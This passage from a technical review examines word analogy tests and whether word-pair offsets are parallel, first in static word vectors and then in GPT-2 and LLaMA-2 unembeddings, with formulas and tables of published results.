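In Linzen's vectors, the literal formula returned either *c* or *b* 98% of the time, so it was right at most 2% of the time. Later researchers also found that accuracy fell sharply, though not as close to zero. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, tested published GloVe vectors of several lengths. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, tested Google's published word2vec vectors, which were trained on news.

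| Vectors and questions | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec, 300 numbers, Google set (Nissim and colleagues) | 71% | 21% |
| GloVe, 50 numbers, Google set (Schluter) | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| GloVe, 100 numbers, Google set (Schluter) | 63.2% | 33.5% |
| GloVe, 300 numbers, Google set (Schluter) | 71.9% | 19.4% |
| GloVe, 300 numbers, BATS (Rogers and colleagues) | 26.1% | 6.0% |

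The multiplicative rule 3CosMul lost less accuracy, falling from 73% to 45% in the test by Nissim and colleagues. This makes sense because a word's similarity to itself is the largest possible, and 3CosMul was designed to stop one large similarity from determining the answer.

A little geometry shows how much the literal test demands. Write *u* for the offset b − a and *v* for the offset d − c, where *d* is the expected word, and suppose that all word vectors have length one, so that ranking by cosine and ranking by distance agree. The computed point c + u lies at a distance ‖u‖ from *c* and ‖u − v‖ from *d*. The expected word therefore beats *c* only if ‖u − v‖ < ‖u‖. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

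cos(u, v) > ‖v‖ / (2‖u‖)

Two offsets of equal length pass the literal test only if their cosine exceeds 0.5, meaning they lie within 60 degrees of each other. If *v* is more than twice as long as *u*, even exactly parallel offsets fail, as in the king and queen example with coordinates. In 300 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is rarely more than about 0.12 from zero. Offsets of equal length with a cosine of 0.3 would therefore fail the literal test even though they agree far more than chance predicts.

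This also suggests that the computed point moves a long way from *c*, but mostly in directions where there are no other words, so *c* remains the nearest. The usual explanation is that the offset is small. Schluter found that when the search returned a question word, it was *c* in 99% of cases, and she inferred that *a* and *b* are often so close together that they cancel out. Rogers and colleagues likewise describe the effect of adding the offset as very small. But the offset between two vectors of length one has length √(2 − 2 cos), and in their GloVe data more than four-fifths of the BATS questions use example pairs with a cosine below 0.7. Those offsets are all longer than 0.77, so most offsets are not small next to a word vector of length one.

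The literal test's failure therefore shows that the offsets are not equal for most questions, though they may still partly agree. Linzen accepts that a sensible person would also exclude the question words, but he objects to treating the resulting score as evidence about the geometry of the vectors, because excluding those words supplies part of the answer.

Exclusion can also make a question impossible to answer. BATS includes questions about the colours of things, such as "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" The right answer is "white", which the search is not allowed to return. Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy with GloVe was about 60% when the cosine between *b* and the expected word was 0.6 to 0.8, but only 10% when it was above 0.9. Nissim and colleagues add cases where two words share a spelling and therefore a vector, such as the verb "split" and its past tense, or Singapore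 the country and Singapore the city.

### Normalised vectors and two-dimensional plots

Schluter objects that the usual rescaling of word vectors to length one distorts the space that training produced. The 300-dimensional GloVe vectors vary in length around an average of about 5, and rescaling discards this variation.

The effect of rescaling on the scores depends on how many dimensions the vectors have. Without rescaling, and with the question words excluded, GloVe's accuracy on the Google set fell from 46.2% to 20.6% with 50 dimensions, but only from 71.9% to 65.3% with 300. When Schluter also allowed the question words as answers, the unscaled 300-dimensional vectors did better than the rescaled ones, 25.9% against 19.4%. Her conclusion that much of the success on analogy tests comes from rescaling fits the 50-dimensional vectors well but the 300-dimensional ones poorly. Still, rescaling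 can change the angle between two offsets, so a study has to state whether it rescaled its vectors.

She also criticises the plots that often accompany analogy results, in which lines from countries to their capitals run side by side. Researchers usually make these plots with principal component analysis (PCA), using the two perpendicular directions along which the points vary most as axes. If the analysis covers the whole vocabulary, there is no reason for the direction from country to capital to lie in that plane. If it covers only countries and capitals, PCA tends to show the gap between the two groups whether or not the pairs match.

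Suppose a plot places countries at horizontal position 0 and capitals at 10, all with heights between −1 and 1. Every line from a country to a capital is then within about 11 degrees of horizontal, even the line from France to Tokyo. Roughly parallel lines in such a plot show that countries and capitals form separate groups, but not that each capital is in the right place relative to its own country.

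Schluter also argues that any analogies in trained word vectors arise more or less by chance. Training places words with similar contexts close together, so Dane, Frenchman and Spaniard form one group and Danish, French and Spanish another. Shuffling the vectors within the first group would break the analogies without changing the average similarity among its members. She is right that grouping alone does not produce analogies. But the training objective also depends on how often Dane occurs near particular words, such as Denmark or Copenhagen, and shuffling the vectors would make predictions of these co-occurrences worse. Her argument does not address whether these finer statistics favour parallel offsets.

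### The gender-bias analogies

Input exclusion had its most public consequences in research on social bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) took the title of their paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, from an analogy found with the standard formula. According to Nissim and colleagues, the paper's own method was different. It starts from a single pair, such as man and woman, and scores every other pair of words *x* and *y* by

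score(x, y) = cos(woman − man, y − x) if ‖y − x‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The output is a ranked list of word pairs whose offsets point in nearly the same direction as the offset from man to woman. The distance limit keeps only pairs of related words. For vectors of length one, it corresponds to a maximum angle of 60 degrees between the two words' vectors. This method has an advantage over the completion test because it compares offsets directly and the researcher does not have to choose an occupation to ask about.

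Nissim and colleagues reran well-known bias questions on the Google News vectors with and without the usual exclusion. The occupation is the second word in these questions, but the arithmetic is the same as before (doctor − man + woman).

| Question | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to what? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to what? | nurse | doctor |
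| man is to computer programmer as woman is to what? | homemaker | computer programmer |

3CosMul gave the same answers. When the input words are excluded, the program cannot return "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer, so returning "nurse" is poor evidence of bias.

The scoring method of Bolukbasi and colleagues has the same limitation for a different reason. The offset from "doctor" to "doctor" is zero and has no direction, so the pair scores 0 and comes last even if the program does not exclude it. For the question about "he" and "she", this method returned "nurse" with or without the exclusion. For "man" and "woman", its answer depended on settings that nobody had justified. With the original distance limit of 1, it returned "nurse" when the vocabulary contained the 10,000 most frequent words, "midwife" with 50,000 and "gynecologist" with 100,000. Lowering the limit to 0.8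 with the 50,000-word vocabulary gave "doctors".

The right-hand column of the table doesn't show that the vectors are free of bias. Without exclusion, the search usually returns an input word whatever the question, as in Nissim and colleagues' example "man is to king as woman is to king". That answer doesn't show that the vectors for king and queen lack information about gender, and the answer "doctor" doesn't show whether the vector for doctor is closer to men than to women. Nissim and colleagues object to using analogies to measure bias, but they say that word vectors do contain human biases and cite several studies that measured them in other ways.

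They also show how much the results depend on the researcher's expectations. Most people ask "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" and few ask the reverse, although the formula can then give a different kind of answer. Manzini and colleagues (2019) accidentally reversed their questions and still found apparent stereotypes by looking down the list of answers. They reported "black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police", but the program had produced "Caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected the error in later versions. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the analogies in those versions, they found one of the reported words at an average position of 7,172 in the list.

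### Averaging the offsets and learning the target class

The two methods with which Drozd and colleagues learned a relation from many example pairs are called 3CosAvg and LRCos. 3CosAvg replaces the single offset with an average over *n* pairs (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and so on. It looks for the word *d* that maximises

cos(d, c + m), where m = (1/n) Σ bᵢ − (1/n) Σ aᵢ

LRCos drops the offset. For countries and capitals, it trains a classifier to recognise capitals, using the known capitals as positive examples and the known countries plus some random words as negative ones. The classifier is a logistic regression, which learns a weight vector *w* and a constant *k* and turns them into a probability. LRCos multiplies this probability by the similarity to the third word:

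score(d) = cos(d, c) / (1 + exp(−(w · d + k)))

Drozd and colleagues always left the tested pair out of the examples. On BATS, with about 50 pairs per relation, they obtained these accuracies:

| Relation type | Vectors | Standard | 3CosAvg | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | skip-gram | 61.0% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
| Inflection | GloVe | 59.9% | 68.8% | 74.6% |
| Derivation | skip-gram | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |
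| Derivation | GloVe | 10.2% | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| Encyclopedic | skip-gram | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Encyclopedic | GloVe | 31.5% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| Lexical | skip-gram | 9.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Lexical | GloVe | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.8% |

LRCos helped most with derivation in the skip-gram vectors, where accuracy quadrupled. It helped less with lexical relations, partly because synonyms do not form a class that a classifier could learn. On the Google set, GloVe's overall accuracy fell from 79.6% with the standard method to 73.7% with LRCos, while the accuracy of vectors made by compressing a table of PMI values rose from 58.1% to 74.6%. A ranking of models by analogy score therefore depends on the search method as well as the vectors.

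LRCos also made different errors from the standard method. In a manual check of answers from the PMI-based vectors on verb pairs such as "follow" and "follows", 43% of the standard method's answers were another form of a word in the question, such as "accepting" when the correct answer was "accepts". LRCos made no errors of this kind, but 18% of its answers were the right form of the wrong verb, such as "realizes" when given "happen", compared with 7% for the standard method.

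LRCos also works without input exclusion. Using GloVe, Rogers and colleagues measured 44.3% on BATS with the question words excluded and 44.7% with them allowed. The classifier can replace the exclusion rule. In a country-capital question, for example, it gives the country a low probability because the country does not resemble a capital. However, accuracy still depends on how close the third word is to the answer. LRCos was right 1.8% of the time when the cosine between them was below 0.1, and 88.5% of the time when it was between 0.8 and 0.9.

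Neither method tests whether offsets are parallel. LRCos trains on a set of capitals and a set of countries, without using which capital belongs to which country. 3CosAvg doesn't use the pairing either. It averages the offsets, but that average, *m*, equals the average capital minus the average country, so it would stay the same if the example pairs were shuffled to match France with Tokyo and Japan with Paris. Both methods can succeed as long as capitals and countries occupy different regions and each capital is fairly close to its own country, even if the individual offsets point in quite different directions.

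## Measuring offsets directly in static word vectors

The most direct way to test for parallel offsets is to compute the offset of every word pair in a relation and compare them. Levy and Goldberg had tried a less direct test that kept the analogy search but ranked candidates by direction alone, choosing the word *d* whose offset from *c* had the highest cosine with *b* − *a*. This rule failed on questions that the standard formula answers correctly. But another word in a large vocabulary can outrank the right one even when the offsets in a relation agree far more than they would by chance. It is difficult to determine how much agreement to expect by chance.

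### Clustering and classifying offsets

Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, collected 12,458 word pairs from 15 relations, leaving out symmetric relations such as synonymy. They then clustered the pairs' offsets by similarity, without using the relation labels. If each relation had its own direction, its pairs would end up in the same group. The table gives each relation's normalised entropy, which measures how widely its pairs were spread over the groups. A value of 0 means that they all fell into one group.

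| Relation | Example | Word2vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb to third person | accept, accepts | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Singular to plural | year, years | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Collective noun | army, ants | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Prefix "re-" | vote, revote | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Whole to part | airplane, cockpit | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Category to member | animal, dog | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Cause or purpose | cook, eat | 0.47 | 0.53 |

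With word2vec, about 90% of the third-person verb pairs fell into a single group. The whole-part pairs split by topic, with separate groups for weapons, dwellings and vehicles. The collective nouns fell into a large mixed group of pairs whose second word was an animal. In the last two cases, the subject matter of the words influenced the offset more than the relation did.

Vylomova and colleagues next trained a linear classifier to name the relation from the offset. On nine relations it reached an F-score of 0.97, where 1 means no errors. The task was fairly easy, because the classifier only had to tell the nine relations apart, and word class alone separates many of them. They then trained a separate classifier for each relation and tested it on equal numbers of real and random word pairs. Many of these classifiers accepted wrong pairs. The one for third-person verbs accepted "have, works",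 which pairs a base form with the third-person form of a different verb.

To correct this, they retrained the classifiers with two kinds of negative examples: real pairs in reverse order, and pairs whose second word came from another pair of the same relation. Precision in the table is the share of accepted pairs that were correct, and recall is the share of correct pairs that the classifier accepted.

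| Relation | Precision | Recall | Precision with negatives | Recall with negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole to part | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Collective noun | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Verb to third person | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Category to member | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Prefix "re-" | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

Some of this success may be memorisation. A classifier trained on "animal, cat" and "animal, dog" can learn to accept any pair that begins with "animal". When the training and test pairs shared no words, the classifiers trained with negative examples stayed precise as the number of random pairs grew, but they missed many more of the correct pairs. The test also contained only real and random pairs, so it doesn't measure how well a classifier separates "know, knew" from "know, took", the distinction that matters for parallel offsets.

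### Why mismatched pairs also agree

Schluter's plots showed that lines from countries to the wrong capitals can look parallel. A short calculation gives the size of this effect. Suppose that country vectors scatter around an average country, that capital vectors scatter around an average capital, and that *D* is the difference between the two averages. Country *i* deviates from its average by eᵢ and capital *j* from its average by fⱼ. The offset of a mismatched pair, such as France and Tokyo, is then

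D + fⱼ − eᵢ

If the deviations are independent, they cancel on average when one multiplies two such offsets, so the expected dot product is ‖D‖². They do not cancel in the length of an offset, whose expected square is ‖D‖² + s, where *s* is the summed variance of the two classes. The average cosine between mismatched offsets is therefore roughly

‖D‖² / (‖D‖² + s)

With ‖D‖² = 1 and s = 3, this is 0.25, even though nothing in the calculation links any country to its own capital. Cosines between random directions rarely exceed 0.12, so a researcher who used them as a baseline would mistake 0.25 for strong evidence of a capital-of direction.

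Correct pairing leaves *D* unchanged and can only reduce the scatter. If Paris differs from the average capital in much the same way as France differs from the average country, subtracting one vector from the other removes most of what is specific to France. If this removes two-thirds of the scatter, *s* falls from 3 to 1 and the average cosine rises from 0.25 to 0.5. That rise is the evidence for a relation between individual words, and measuring it requires comparing the correct pairs with shuffled ones.

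### Offset concentration and pairing consistency

In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar turned this comparison into a standard measurement. They first split up the quantity that the completion test rewards. With *u* for the offset b − a and *v* for d − c, and leaving aside the vectors' lengths,

(c + u) · d = c · d + u · v + u · c

Only the middle term measures whether the offsets agree. In the Google News word2vec vectors, its average was positive for all 40 BATS relations but almost always smaller than the average of the first term, which measures how close the third word is to the answer.

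Their offset concentration score is the average cosine between the offsets of a relation. For *N* word pairs with offsets o₁ to o_N,

OCS = (1 / (N(N − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} cos(oᵢ, oⱼ)

The pairing consistency score (PCS) compares the same cosines with those of mismatched pairs. The program keeps the first words of a relation in place, shuffles the second words so that no true pair remains, and recomputes the cosines. It then calculates the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the true pairs is higher than one from the shuffled pairs. The PCS is this probability averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 means correct pairing makes no difference, and 1 means every true cosine exceeds every shuffled one.

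For example, three word pairs have three offsets, which give three cosines when compared with each other. If the cosines are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 for the true pairs and 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05 after a shuffle, the true value is higher in seven of the nine comparisons, so the score is 0.78.

The results for the Google News vectors on BATS show how much the shuffled baseline matters. The first three rows are concentration scores.

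| Word pairs | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Shuffled pairs | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Random first words, real second words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| PCS of the correct pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

Pairs of random words had a concentration of zero. For encyclopedic relations, shuffling lowered the score only from 0.198 to 0.170, and replacing all the first words with random ones raised it slightly. Nearly all the agreement therefore comes from the second words being close together. Deliberately mismatched classes within the encyclopedic type scored 0.260, higher than the correct pairs, possibly because those classes are further apart, which makes *D* larger.

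For inflection, correct pairing raises the cosine from 0.111 to 0.295. Under the formula above, the scatter falls from about eight times ‖D‖² to about 2.4 times, a reduction of about 70%. For encyclopedic relations, the reduction is only about 17%. These percentages are rough because each score is an average over ten relations, but the difference is large.

Offsets can have a high PCS and still be far from parallel. An average cosine of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) describes the offsets as closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though more parallel than those of unmatched pairs.

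The same offsets look better aligned when one compares each of them with the relation's average direction instead of with one another. Fournier and colleagues show that the average cosine then becomes

√(1/N + ((N − 1)/N) · OCS)

With 50 pairs, a concentration of 0.295 corresponds to a similarity of 0.56 to the average offset. Even a concentration of zero gives 0.14, because each offset is part of the average it is compared with. Leaving the tested pair out of the average removes the 0.14 at zero concentration. Any report of offsets "aligned with the concept direction" has to be read with the difference between concentration and similarity to the average in mind.

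### Six sets of vectors compared

Fournier and colleagues also measured pairing consistency in five other sets of vectors. Dict2vec adds information from dictionaries, and Numberbatch adds information from a database of general knowledge. For the language models BERT and GPT-2, they used the fixed token vectors. The last column gives the standard completion accuracy on inflection, with the question words excluded.

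| Vectors | PCS, inflection | PCS, derivation | PCS, encyclopedic | PCS, lexical | Completion, inflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 | 68.6% |
| GloVe | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.623 | 0.550 | 64.5% |
| Dict2vec | 0.700 | 0.630 | 0.628 | 0.534 | 50.3% |
| Numberbatch | 0.924 | 0.805 | 0.674 | 0.552 | 36.0% |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.517 | 56.8% |
| GPT-2 | 0.651 | 0.732 | 0.513 | 0.508 | 11.9% |

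Numberbatch has the most consistent pairs in all four relation types, although its completion accuracy on inflection is about half that of word2vec. Word2vec and GloVe complete encyclopedic analogies more accurately than derivational ones, but their derivational pairs are more consistent. Fournier and colleagues attribute the higher encyclopedic accuracy to the grouping of words into classes.

GPT-2 uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, so the GPT-2 row also covers unembedding offsets. In 2020, before Park and colleagues published their measurements, Fournier and colleagues found some pairing consistency in these offsets for grammatical relations and almost none for encyclopedic and lexical ones. They used ordinary cosines, unlike Park and colleagues.

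### What a weak shared direction is worth

Even weakly aligned offsets can help a search. In *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, Montalvão (2022) used the rank of the right answer to estimate how many bits of information each part of the question provides. Each bit halves the number of likely answers, so picking one word out of GloVe's vocabulary of 400,000 takes 18.6 bits. On the Google set, closeness to the third word provided 15.3 of these bits on average, and the offset added 1.8. The offset added 5.1 bits for superlatives but only 0.5 for plurals, and it made the search worse for the lexical relations in BATS.

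Montalvão concludes that closeness matters far more than the analogy. This is true when both are measured in bits, but the last few bits determine which word ranks first. For the capitals of all countries, the offset added 1.6 bits, which raised the estimated accuracy from 27.5% to 81.0%. Part of that gain may again come from the classes, since even a mismatched country-capital offset moves the search towards capitals.

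Some of the variation around the shared direction is systematic. Shafaei-Bajestan, Moradipour-Tari and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic properties of English nominal pluralization*, examined 14,699 pairs of singular and plural nouns in word2vec. The plural offsets clustered by meaning. For example, the offsets for fruit words were more similar to one another than to those for other nouns. Using a different offset for each class of noun predicted plurals better than adding one fixed offset. *Making sense of spoken plurals* (2022) also reports that class-specific offsets bring the predicted vectors closer to the real ones. A single direction therefore only approximates the plural relation, even though it is among the most regular relations in these studies.

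One offset cannot represent every relation that people see between two words. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, also collected ratings of how similar two relations are, from 1 to 7. The comparison of "angry, smile" with "exhausted, run" received 4.76 when "angry, smile" came first and 2.36 when "exhausted, run" came first. In the first order, people may think of "an angry person doesn't want to smile" and "an exhausted person doesn't want to run". In the second, they may think of "running makes a person exhausted", which has no counterpart for smiling. Order made a significant difference in 77 of 500 comparisons, where chance would produce about 25. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, so it cannot reproduce these differences.

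### Rotations instead of translations

Adding the same offset to every word is a translation. Ethayarajh (2019), in *Rotate King to get Queen*, proposed that a relation could also be an orthogonal transformation, a matrix *R* that rotates or reflects the space and preserves lengths and angles. The same *R* would take king close to queen and man close to woman. The offsets produced by a rotation need not be parallel. For example, a quarter turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), so the offsets are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are at right angles.

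For each relation in the Google set, Ethayarajh computed the average offset *m* in GloVe. He then took 2,000 random words and fitted the orthogonal matrix that came closest to moving each word vector *x* to *x* + *m*. He also fitted a matrix *A* by least squares, without the orthogonality condition. He tested each transformation by applying it to the first word of a pair and checking whether the word nearest the result was the second.

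| Measure | Orthogonal | Any linear map | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.1% | 79.8% | 78.2% |
| Accuracy, cities and states | 52.9% | 89.7% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy, currencies | 30.0% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Average cosine with the right word | 0.743 | 0.749 | 0.768 |

All three accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because *m* is an average over the same pairs that the test uses. Ethayarajh concludes that orthogonal and linear maps can represent relations as well as translations do. The experiment supports this, but it is much weaker evidence that relations in GloVe are rotations, because both matrices were trained to reproduce a translation, without using the true pairs.

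For the unrestricted map, one can work out what the imitation amounts to. Writing x̄ for the average of the sampled word vectors and *S* for the average of the matrices x xᵀ, the least-squares solution is

A x = x + k(x) m, where k(x) = x̄ᵀ S⁻¹ x

*A* therefore moves every word either parallel to *m* or directly opposite to it, by an amount k(x) that varies from word to word, so its slightly higher accuracy is evidence against equal offsets but not against parallel ones. If the average word vector x̄ were zero, both *A* and the best orthogonal matrix would leave every word where it was.

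A fairer test would fit the matrix to real word pairs. Ethayarajh avoided this because most relations in the set have fewer than 250 pairs, too few to determine a matrix for 300-dimensional vectors. Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues had enough plural nouns to try it. They used FRACSS, a method that learns a matrix from singular and plural vectors. Its predictions were closer to the real plurals in direction than those of the class-specific offsets, though not in length. But a 300-by-300 matrix has 90,000 parameters, compared with 300 for an offset, so a better fit in direction does not by itself show that pluralisation is a rotation.

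## Parallel word-pair differences in language model unembeddings

In GPT-2, the unembedding offsets of grammatical pairs agreed to some extent, while those of factual and lexical pairs hardly agreed at all. Park and colleagues studied a larger model, LLaMA-2, and first defined what it means for offsets to share a direction. They note that researchers had used "linear representation" in at least three senses: that the offsets of word pairs share a direction, that a linear classifier can read a concept from a model's vectors, or that adding a vector changes the concept in the output. Their definition concerns the first sense, and a short theorem links it to the second. Testing the third requires separate experiments that intervene on the model.

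### Concepts and counterfactual pairs

Park and colleagues define a concept as any feature of the output that can change while everything else stays the same, such as whether a word is English or French, or whether it refers to a man or a woman. They consider only concepts with two values and put the values in a fixed order, so male→female and female→male have opposite directions. Formally, a concept *W* is a hidden variable that depends on the text so far and influences the next word.

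Each concept has a set of counterfactual pairs, written (Y(0), Y(1)), whose two words differ only in the value of *W*. For male→female, these include (man, woman) and (king, queen). The definition assumes that the output word determines the value of *W*, so "king" always means male.

A vector γ̄_W is the unembedding representation of *W* if every counterfactual pair satisfies

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α γ̄_W, with α > 0

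The number α can differ from pair to pair. Park and colleagues call the set of all positive multiples of a vector its cone, so the definition requires all the offsets of a concept to lie in one cone. They chose a cone over a full line because the sign matters. For example, the offset from queen to king points the opposite way from the offset from man to woman. The requirement is the claim of parallel offsets applied to all pairs of a concept. The parallelogram model of 1973 would also require α to be the same for every pair.

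### From offsets to odds

Substituting the definition into the earlier formula for the log-odds between two words gives the measurement theorem:

log [P(Y(1) | x) / P(Y(0) | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))) = α (λ(x) · γ̄_W)

The first equality holds for any two words in any model with a softmax output, and only the second uses the definition. The odds for every counterfactual pair therefore depend only on the number λ(x) · γ̄_W and the factor α, which depends on the pair but not on the text.

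Suppose the offset from king to queen is exactly parallel to the offset from man to woman and 1.5 times as long. The log-odds are then 1.5 times as large, so the odds of queen over king equal the odds of woman over man raised to the power 1.5.

| Odds of woman to man | Odds of queen to king |
|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 to 9 | 1 to 27 |

Conversely, if the two log-odds keep the same positive ratio over a set of texts whose context vectors span the whole space, the offsets must be parallel. One could therefore establish exact parallelism from the model's probabilities alone.

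Exact parallelism is implausible. After "the most powerful piece in chess is the", a good model should favour "queen" over "king". If the offsets were exactly parallel, the model would also have to favour "woman" over "man" there. Training would hardly penalise that error, since both words are unlikely in that position, but nothing in the text justifies it. The offset from "king" to "queen" more plausibly has one part that it shares with other male-female pairs and another that reflects how these two words are used in chess, playing cards and the names of rock bands. Park and colleagues likewise expect the definition to hold only approximately in practice.

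The theorem connects word pairs to linear probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property from a weighted sum of a vector's entries. Park and colleagues argue that the offset direction has one advantage over a probe as a classifier, which is that it excludes properties that are merely correlated with the target. If French text were mostly about men, a probe for French could learn to rely on signs of maleness, whereas offsets between English words and their French translations would not contain them.

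They tested the connection on 218 French and 214 Spanish passages from Wikipedia. The French→Spanish direction, which they had computed from word pairs, separated the context vectors of the two groups, and the male→female direction did not. However, this result says little about whether the offsets are parallel. Averaging the offsets of *n* word pairs and taking the dot product with a context vector gives

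(1/n) Σ log [P(Spanish wordᵢ | x) / P(French wordᵢ | x)]

which is the average log-odds of the Spanish words over their French translations. Any model that expects Spanish words in Spanish text will give this a high value, even if its offsets are at right angles to one another.

### The word pairs for LLaMA-2

In the LLaMA-2 model used in the main experiment, each unembedding vector has 4,096 numbers. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts with 641 word pairs in total. In the main text they attribute 22 of the concepts to BATS, but according to the sources listed in their appendix, only 18 came from it. ChatGPT-4 generated the pairs for eight concepts, including size, capitalisation and the four language pairs, and the capital cities came from a separate list.

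Both words of a pair had to be single tokens, because only tokens have unembedding vectors. LLaMA-2, for example, splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the whole word has no vector. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, later reused the same concepts to study context vectors, which allow words of several tokens. Their longer lists roughly indicate how many pairs the single-token restriction removed.

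| Concept | Example | Pairs in the longer list | Pairs for LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular → plural | album, albums | 100 | 63 |
| Verb → third person | accept, accepts | 50 | 32 |
| French → Spanish | année, año | 180 | 35 |
| Country → capital | Austria, Vienna | 158 | 15 |
| Male → female | actor, actress | 52 | 11 |
| Verb → "-able" | accept, acceptable | 50 | 6 |
| Adjective → "un-" | able, unable | 50 | 5 |

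Tokenisers tend to give single tokens to frequent strings, so the remaining words are mostly common ones and the results may not extend to rarer vocabulary. It is harder to avoid tokens whose vectors serve several unrelated purposes. For example, the French words "bas" and "est" are single tokens, but the model also uses them to build English words such as "basalt" and "estuary". Park and colleagues say that this overlap adds a lot of noise.

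The 27 concepts also overlap, so they provide less evidence than 27 independent concepts would. Six of them are offsets between pairs of four verb forms (accept, accepts, accepting, accepted), and any three offsets that connect all four forms determine the other three. The French→German and German→Spanish offsets also add up to French→Spanish. If the word lists matched exactly, at most 23 of the 27 directions would be independent. Most of the concepts are also grammatical, since 15 of the 18 from BATS concern inflection or derivation.

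### Projecting the held-out pairs

For each word pair in a concept, Park and colleagues averaged the offsets of all the other pairs and rescaled the average to length one. They then projected the omitted pair's offset onto this direction. A large positive projection means that the offset extends far in the average direction of the others. For comparison, they also projected the offsets of 100,000 random word pairs onto the concept's direction.

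They measured lengths and projections with what they call the causal inner product,

⟨u, v⟩_C = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. This amounts to whitening the vectors first, so that the vocabulary varies equally in all directions, and then taking ordinary dot products. Exactly parallel offsets stay parallel under whitening, but it can change the angle between two offsets that are only roughly aligned. Any figure for how parallel they are therefore depends on the choice of inner product. The argument for this particular choice concerns whether independent concepts are at right angles.

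For 26 of the 27 concepts, the held-out offsets projected substantially further along the concept's direction than the random differences did. The exception was thing→part, with pairs such as bus and seats. This agrees with Vylomova and colleagues' finding that whole-part pairs split up by topic in static vectors. Thing→part was also the only lexical relation among the 18 concepts from BATS, and static vectors did worst on lexical relations. BATS has ten of them, so LLaMA-2 has hardly been tested on the relations most likely to fail. In the appendix, Park and colleagues write more loosely that "some concepts, such as" this one lack a representation, which leaves it unclear whether others came close to failing.

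The success of the thing→colour concept could be due simply to repeated colour words. The concept has 21 pairs, such as ant and black, but English has only about a dozen common colour words, so some must occur more than once. Two offsets that end in the same word share that word's vector. If the vectors for "black" and two black things have equal length and are at right angles to one another, the two offsets have a cosine of 0.5, even though the vectors contain no information about the things' colours. Leaving out one pair does not remove this effect if another pair with the same colour remains.

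### The angles behind the projections

Park and colleagues present their results as histograms of projections, and a projection depends on an offset's length as well as its direction. Their choice of inner product allows a rough conversion to angles. After whitening, the unembedding vectors have a variance of one in every direction, so the difference between two randomly drawn tokens has a variance of two along any fixed direction, or a standard deviation of about 1.4. The expected squared length of that difference is 2 × 4,096, which corresponds to a length of about 90.

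Most of the histograms have axes marked to 10 or 20 on either side of zero. For a random pair, a projection of 20 would be about 14 standard deviations from zero. Yet if the offset is about 90 long, its cosine with the concept's direction is only 0.22, an angle of 77 degrees. Related words may lie closer together than random ones, which would make their offsets shorter and the cosines higher.

As in static vectors, the offsets agree even less with one another than with their average. For example, if a concept has 32 pairs, as verb→third person does, and their offsets have equal length and a cosine of 0.1 with one another (an angle of 84 degrees), each offset has a cosine of 0.28 with the average of the other 31. In 4,096 dimensions, this is about 18 standard deviations above the mean for a random direction. The histograms can therefore be clearly separate from those of random pairs even when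 individual offsets are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, as Fournier and Dunbar found for word2vec.

This limits what can be concluded from the measurement theorem. If the cosine between two offsets is 0.1, the shared part accounts for only a small fraction of either offset, and the odds of woman over man poorly predict the odds of queen over king for an arbitrary text. They would predict them better for texts whose context vectors differ mainly along the shared direction. The average direction can still be useful, because the parts specific to each pair cancel, but it describes the set of pairs better than it describes any single pair.

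### Later measurements

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, measured cosines between offsets in LLaMA-2, mainly to check a theory of why offsets align. Offsets from the same concept had "nontrivial alignment", while offsets from different concepts were almost at right angles. This shows that the alignment is specific to each concept, because a direction common to all the pairs, such as one from frequent to rare words, would also have aligned the offsets of different concepts. But Jiang and colleagues used the same word pairs and model as Park and colleagues, and Veitch is an author of both papers, so the result is not an independent replication.

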